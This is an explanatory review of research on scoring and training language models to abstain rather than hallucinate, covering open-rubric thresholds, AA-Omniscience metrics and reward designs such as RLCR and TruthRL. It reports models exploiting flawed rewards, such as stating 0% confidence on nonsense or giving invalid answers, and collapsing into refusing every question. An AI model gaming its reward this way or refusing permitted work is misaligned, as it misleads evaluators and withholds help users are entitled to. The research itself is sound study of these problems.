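Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

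q − (1 − q)L

The average score for answering is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the correctness threshold, t. A test designer who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t). The average score is then (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when q is above the threshold and negative when q is below it.

For example, a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. These are the expected scores for answering at several thresholds:

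| Threshold (t) | Penalty (L) | Model is 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Their formula gives 3, the value they use in *Nature*. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

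A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, the model that is 60% sure scores 0.6 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this version into the penalty version, so both rank responses in the same order. The AMC 10 and 12 competitions work this way, with 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank, so their threshold is 0.25.

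A single threshold checks only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. Varying the threshold tests confidence more finely. Suppose the test draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and the model answers whenever its confidence p is above t. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average score in the credit version is

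py + (1 − p²)/2 = ½ + y/2 − ½(p − y)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it equals minus half the Brier score. So a model gets the best average score by acting on its true probability at every threshold, just as it would by reporting that probability on a test graded with the Brier score.

### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will be scored. Most earlier work on error penalties applied them only when scoring the answers, so the model never saw them. Kalai and colleagues mention one exception, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that stated the penalties in the prompt.

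If questions don't state the penalty for errors, the ranking of models depends on which penalty the evaluator chooses. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 0.49 on accuracy when the questions stated no rule, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37. Rescoring the same answers with a penalty of 1 put Claude first with 0.07, followed by GPT-5 with 0.05 and Grok with 0.02. A model that doesn't know the penalty has to choose one level of caution, and no level is best under both scoring rules. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high.

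Stating the rule also avoids an argument over the right penalty. A made-up acronym expansion does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit, so no single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to agree on an undisclosed penalty, but that a stated one can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still allow objective grading.

Behavioural calibration means answering when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstaining when it is below. (The preprint's definition reverses the two by mistake.) An evaluator can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds. Suppose a model answers 800 questions at t = 0.5 and 600 of the same questions at t = 0.75. Its chance of being right on the 200 it dropped should be between 50% and 75%, so it should have answered roughly 100 to 150 of them correctly at the lower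 threshold. This test doesn't require the model to state a percentage, or the evaluator to group different wordings of the same answer to measure the model's confidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests because one extra test of hallucination can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. They give SWE-bench as an example of a test that could include an explicit confidence threshold. A model would then submit a software patch only if its confidence that the patch worked was above the threshold.

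### Four frontier models under a stated rule

In a *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question once with no scoring rule and then with a stated credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 0, they told the model to make its best guess. They stated a credit because it is simpler to understand than a penalty, and a small comparison suggested that stating a penalty gives similar results.

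In every condition, they also tried the consistency check from their accuracy comparison, which has a model abstain when its two answers disagree. Abstaining is pointless when the stated penalty is 0, so in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

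| Model | No rule, penalty 0 | No rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, penalty 0 | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

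The code's guide, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so it isn't certain which model produced the results reported for GPT-5.

The check had lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, but it raised every score when the questions stated the scoring rule, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, whereas grading on accuracy discourages it.

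The penalty accounts for most of that reversal. Even when the questions stated no rule, a penalty of 1 made the check worthwhile for all four models. The gain at a stated penalty of 0 comes from a different procedure, picking the better of two answers, which never produces an abstention. A developer could use that procedure on an ordinary accuracy test and would probably gain there too. The experiment is therefore good evidence for penalising errors, but weaker evidence that stating the rule makes the check attractive.

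Without the check, stating the rule raised scores at a penalty of 1 by 0.03 for Gemini, 0.07 for Claude, 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Grok. Grok and Claude scored about as well with only the stated rule as with only the check. In all but one case, the models also abstained more as the threshold rose.

Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was instructed to guess, while the other three models' scores barely changed. Claude had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, so ordinary accuracy understated its knowledge. When every model attempted every question, Claude's gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4.

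Stating the rule reversed the accuracy ranking of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. With no rule, o4-mini was more accurate, but when the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones, so it had been abstaining on questions it was less likely to get right.

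At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence.

The result shows that the models behave overconfidently on SimpleQA, but not why. A model might overestimate its chance of being right, or it might have a reasonable internal estimate and fail to apply the rule. SimpleQA's questions are also deliberately hard, so overconfidence is more likely to appear there than on an ordinary mix of questions.

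### AA-Omniscience

Some tests already subtract points for errors. The most prominent is AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so abstaining leaves it unchanged. With this penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

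In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 would have scored at least as well by refusing every question.

Scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on this version than on the old one, so the new questions can't explain the improvement. Models don't seem to have improved by partly memorizing the public questions either, since scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

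The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of its failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of those is about 40% of all questions. About 43% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues instead use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a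 share of all questions.

The table shows how much the measures can differ. Some figures are calculated from published ones and are approximate because of rounding. The two Claude and Gemini models from 2025 were evaluated on the original test, so their results aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Main score | Hallucination rate |
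|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 40% | 6% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current test. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but makes far fewer errors, and it ranks first on the main score, which favors abstaining over answering wrongly.

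The hallucination rate is a poor measure by itself because a model can get a low rate by answering almost nothing. In an earlier edition of the results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first with a rate of 1%. In the current edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score, which means it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

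A model's hallucination rate can also get worse when the model learns something. Suppose it gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 33%, or 20 errors out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it makes the same 20 errors, but its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%. The main score would instead improve, from 20 to 40.

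AA-Omniscience has only one penalty, so it can't test whether a model adapts to different stakes. That would require asking the same questions under several stated scoring rules.

### User preferences and computing cost

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised two practical objections in a 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow*. One is that users want confident answers and would abandon an assistant that often said it didn't know. The other is that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, which is expensive for a service that handles a huge number of questions.

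The objection that users prefer confident answers applies more to the product than to the test. A model that passes a test with an open rubric can still guess in conversation when a user wants a guess. But if users do prefer confident answers, companies have a commercial reason to build models that guess, whatever the benchmarks reward, and changing the scoring would achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

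It is unclear how strong that commercial pressure is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that abstain on a large share of SimpleQA questions, so abstaining evidently doesn't make a model unsellable. But most people don't use an assistant mainly for obscure trivia, and SimpleQA results don't show how many users leave when a model says "I don't know".

The objection about cost applies only to some methods. The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, so it uses roughly three model calls instead of one. Going by the costs listed in *Reproducing the experiments*, these calls averaged about 3 cents per question, ranging from under 1 cent for Claude to over 4 cents for Grok. That is small for a medical question but large for a free chatbot. Stating a rule adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. GPT-5-mini also abstained on SimpleQA without a second answer to compare.

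### Which threshold to use

A stated threshold gives developers a clear target, but they still don't know which threshold matters most. In the *Nature* results with a stated rule, GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Grok at a penalty of 0 and behind it at a penalty of 1. Gemini leads at both penalties, and one model could in theory be best at every threshold. But to rank the other models in a single list, a leaderboard's designers still have to decide how much each threshold counts.

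Penalties for wrong answers and credits for abstaining are equivalent at any one threshold t, but not when a leaderboard averages over several thresholds. Converting a credit into a penalty divides the score by 1 − t, so in an average of penalty scores, a given change in the credit score at t = 0.9 counts ten times as much as at t = 0. Averaging the credit scores would weight all thresholds equally and keep the result between 0 and 1.

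Kalai and colleagues sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained, a scheme they acknowledge is deliberately simple. A date that is wrong by a day gets the same penalty as one that is wrong by a century, and hedging doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Too much abstention

High penalties can favour useless models. On SimpleQA, a program that always abstains outscores all four frontier models at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would top a leaderboard that used only those penalties. Including a penalty of 0 solves this, because a model that never answers then gets the lowest possible score.

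Even a sensible method of abstaining discards some correct answers. In the *Nature* results with no stated rule, roughly a third of the Gemini answers that the consistency check withheld were right, as were between about 19% and 29% of those withheld from the other three models. A user willing to accept an answer with a 20% chance of being right would be better off without the check for most of these models, while one who needs to be at least 50% sure would be better off with it for all four.

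A model needs good discrimination to score well on a test that rewards abstention. Better scoring can encourage the model to use the information it has about its own uncertainty, but its score will stay low if it has little of that information.

### Following the rule only when a test states it

Real users rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests have the advantage of looking more like real questions. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't, and an open-rubric test would still give it full marks.

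The existing results don't rule this out. They show that models respond to a stated rule, which is the flexibility an open rubric is meant to test. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them. A model's behaviour under a stated rule is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour without one. Grok's score at a penalty of 1 was 0.22 when the question stated the rule and 0.02 when it didn't.

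Companies could partly solve this problem by stating the threshold themselves. Kalai and colleagues note that the instruction can go in the system message, the text a developer gives a model before the user's first question. A company that builds a medical assistant could set the threshold at 0.9 there, so users would never have to mention it. But the negative scores at a penalty of 9 suggest that frontier models would not have followed such an instruction reliably, at least in February 2026.

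A good evaluation would therefore test models both with and without a stated rule. Questions without a rule would need enough context for a reasonable person to judge how harmful an error would be. For example, a question about a drug dose could come from someone about to take it. Kalai and colleagues see value in such tests but point out that assessing different harms is difficult.

### Whether benchmarks have adopted the idea

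Error penalties have gained some adoption, but open rubrics have gained little. The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, published more than seven months after the preprint, doesn't name any established benchmark that had added an open-rubric version. Anthropic's "net score" penalises errors, but it is a measure in one company's report.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking that combines several tests, is the clearest case of partial adoption. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each counted for 6.25% of the total. In the current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy 10% and hallucination rate 5%. So a general leaderboard now rewards models for not giving wrong answers, though with less weight than before.

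The Index uses the hallucination rate instead of the main AA-Omniscience score, so a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1's results are roughly 68% right, 22% wrong and 10% neither. A model with these results gets 6.8 points from accuracy and 1.6 from its hallucination rate, for a total of 8.4. If it also answered the remaining 10% correctly, accuracy would add 7.8 points. But all of its remaining failures would be wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would be 100% and add nothing. The total would fall to 7.8, even though the model made no additional errors. If the Index used the main score instead, the total would rise.

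The other eight tests make up 85% of the Index, and the methodology mentions no credit for abstaining in any of them. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that counts for 15%, an agent can give up on a task but is instructed to do so only if the task is impossible, not because it is difficult. AutomationBench-AA gives an agent zero if it breaks certain restrictions, which discourages reckless actions. But doing nothing also scores zero, so an unsure agent still has nothing to lose by trying.

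The Index now uses HLE-Diamond, a revised 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, which was one of the tests in the 2025 review of binary grading. Artificial Analysis scores it by whether the model's first answer is correct, so "I don't know" still gets the same zero as a wrong answer.

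## Training with rewards that count uncertainty

The most direct way to test whether incentives affect guessing is to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the results. Since 2025, several groups have done this using questions with known answers. Some reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, and others reward it for abstaining. Most of these groups can score uncertainty against the correct answers, whereas Leng and colleagues corrected a reward model's preference for confident wording.

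### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the usual point for a right answer and subtract a penalty for misstated confidence. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.1 costs only 0.01.

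If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

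The choice of penalty matters. These are the expected rewards for a model that states its true confidence, under three possible rules:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

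With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Log loss fails for a similar reason, even with the point for correctness. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns about −0.19 on average. When the chance of being correct is below about 65%, a model would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Raising the reward for correctness shrinks this range of probabilities but never removes it, because expected log loss becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero.

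In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the log-loss reward, the model gave that invalid answer nearly every time and got 0% right, compared with 34.4% with the Brier reward. Accuracy did not collapse on ordinary questions, where it was 59.5% with log loss and 62.1% with Brier. A model might never try the invalid answer unless the prompt mentions it, as the toy prompt did.

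Some newer rewards also lack the guarantee. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two that are not proper scoring rules, one of which uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

### What the confidence reward changed

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary binary reward (RLVR) and another with the Brier version, which they call RLCR. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer usually depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. They also ran a second comparison on maths problems. In the table, "Other tests" means averages over five or six datasets outside the training domain.

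| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

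Within the training domain, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the calibration error equalled the error rate, as it would for a model whose stated confidence is always 100%. RLVR still lowered the in-domain calibration error from the base model's 0.53 by raising accuracy. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, RLVR made calibration worse.

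The two trained models also had different prompts, since the RLCR prompt included instructions to analyse uncertainty before stating a confidence. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

The result held in two other models, though the difference was smaller in Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 after training with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR.

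A model trained with RLCR still guesses. It answers every HotpotQA question and gets 38% wrong, but it attaches a lower confidence to the doubtful answers. Someone then has to decide which answers to discard, and the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. The simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that, at about that AUROC, removing most errors also removes about half the correct answers.

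A separate classifier can provide much of the same information without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the RLVR model's answers, and this classifier reached an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other tests, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier.

### Training with a stated threshold

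The RLCR reward is closely related to the open-rubric tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose such a test sets its confidence threshold at random, and a model answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold. The model's average score is then the RLCR reward, apart from constants.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tried both versions in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and penalised errors to match. After a short run on maths problems, Qwen3-4B abstained at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It also abstained too often when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

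The second version, in which the model stated a confidence and the researchers averaged the reward over all thresholds, worked better. On BeyondAIME, a hard maths test, they measured how much abstaining improved each model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. The log of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5, or factors of about 2.2 and 1.2 if the logs are natural. This measure compares each model with itself when it always answers, so the result doesn't mean that their small model was more reliable than GPT-5.

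Wu and colleagues also report that the maths-trained model had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was much less accurate. This is some evidence that calibration learned on maths carries over to factual questions. But a model that gets nearly every question wrong can reach a low calibration error just by stating low confidence each time.

### A reward for saying "I don't know"

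*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether changing only the reward reduces guessing. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already trained as assistants, on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several replies to the same question, so the binary reward pushes abstention down whenever one of them is right. The three-way reward does this too, but it favours abstention when the other replies are all wrong. These are the average results on four sets of questions, without access to documents:

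| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward almost eliminated the models' initial abstention, and wrong answers rose by about ten percentage points. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 30 points, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the binary reward. If the paired models know the same things, only about 12% of Llama's extra answers under the binary reward were right, and 15% of Qwen's. The three-way reward favors abstaining on those questions because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining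 only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The abstentions were also appropriate. With documents supplied, the Llama model trained on the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the version trained on the binary reward hallucinated on nearly all of them.

Some of this carried over to GSM8K, although training had included no maths. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" transferred far worse. The resulting model refused 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got only 2.4% right.

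### How much an abstention should earn

Suppose a model scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while training two small assistants on medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. Each table cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

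| Abstention reward (r) | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a higher reward for abstaining, both models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points, but Granite's shift to refusing every question is far larger than that.

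Before training, Granite got 46.8% of questions right when it had to answer all of them, which would earn an average reward of −0.06. Refusing everything earns more than that when r is 0 or 0.3, the two settings in which Granite mostly refused. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average reward of 0.35, which is higher than every value of r in the experiment. Granite would still have earned the most by answering only the questions it was fairly sure of, but it did not learn to do this in training.

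Open-ended maths caused the opposite problem. Before reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems, so training almost never sampled an abstention to reward. After training with r = −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% of answers right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They compare this favourably with the untrained model, which got about 46% right and 54% wrong. However, the share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, while the share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower.

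Wei and colleagues tested three values of r on CRAG, with documents available. Raising r from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that zero works best, judging by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Training with r = 0 optimizes exactly that score, so another measure of usefulness could favour another value.

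### When abstaining earns as much as a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between a reply and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same 1 as a right answer, and a model could seemingly get full reward by refusing every question.

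They trained Qwen3-8B this way on ordinary user requests, then tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science exam. They prompted the model to abstain when unsure. The overall shares of right answers in the table are calculated from the published error and abstention rates.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
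|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives the fall in wrong answers as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points.) The model could still produce the answers it withheld. When the prompt required a best guess, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, both slightly higher than before training.

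The same reward reduced errors in longer texts. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same, at 8.6 against 8.8.

Chen and colleagues credit the starting model and the KL penalty for preventing total refusal. The starting model already answered most questions, and the penalty discourages unnecessary change. This can work because the optimum with a KL penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Right answers and abstentions both earn 1, so they grow by the same factor, and only wrong answers shrink. If the starting model is right 90% of the time on a question, wrong 8% and abstains 2%, then once the wrong answers are gone, right answers and abstentions keep their ratio of 45 to 1, and the model is right about 98% of the time. On a question that starts at 5% right, 85% wrong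 and 10% abstained, it ends up abstaining two thirds of the time.

That calculation assumes the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose instead that it starts with a 90% chance of giving one particular answer, which has probability p of being right, and a 10% chance of abstaining. With the penalty used for this model, β = 0.001, the optimal model would be more likely to answer than abstain only if p were above about 99.8%. The trained model was right on only 40% of the PopQA questions it attempted, so training evidently stopped far from the optimum, or its effects carried over only partly to these questions. The researchers planned to stop training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

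The strength of the penalty therefore has to be chosen carefully. In a comparison of different strengths, when the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies that gave the checker little to contradict.

### Why error penalties can lead to total refusal

Granite's collapse fits the theory in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that first choose between answering and abstaining. If a is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty toward the starting model contain the factor a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to make it answer more often.

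The size of the KL penalty doesn't rule out total refusal either. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence from it of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per question. If 40% of the starting model's answers are right and each error loses a point, refusing every question raises the average score by about 0.18 points per question.

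In their theory, collapse can occur only if answering every question loses points on average and the questions share the parameters that control abstention. Because these parameters are shared, penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia and tracking 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

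GRPO can also change the effective threshold, because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose one of eight replies is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. The answer's rescaled reward is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was set to 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, training encourages the model to answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer intended a threshold of 90%.

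Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues also suggest that a model may not lose points by answering everything on the questions used in such successful studies. For their own experiments, they deliberately chose mixtures of questions on which answering everything does lose points. They also forced the model to decide whether to answer in its first token, so the theory may not describe free-form refusals.

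Their remedy is to have the model answer every question in training, reward both correctness and calibrated confidence, and apply a threshold only when the model is used. This resembles RLCR but gives correctness more weight. RLCR's maximum expected reward, p², is almost flat near zero, so the model has little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Giving correctness a weight of 2 changes the maximum to p² + p, which still rises near zero. On the same mixture of questions, this approach raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test stated confidence.

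*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. It keeps abstention as an action but rewards it less on questions the agent can often answer, and adds a penalty if training drifts toward refusal. *KARL* (2026), another proposal of this kind, describes excessive refusal and lost accuracy as continuing problems for earlier methods.

### Whether rewards caused the guessing

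These experiments show that incentives can change how often a model guesses. When the binary version of *TruthRL* graded abstentions as errors, the model stopped abstaining. Reinforcement learning with such a reward can therefore make a model guess more, at least on factual questions. Kalai and colleagues' argument had lacked this experimental evidence.

A reward for abstaining could reduce guessing whatever had caused it, though, so its success doesn't identify the original cause. The models in *TruthRL* already answered more than half of the questions wrongly before this training, and the experiment doesn't show why.

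Kalai and colleagues emphasise the indirect effect of the benchmarks that developers use to choose between models, but none of these studies varied those benchmarks either. To test the direct effect of the reward on a deployed assistant, its developer would have to repeat the last stages of training and change only the reward.

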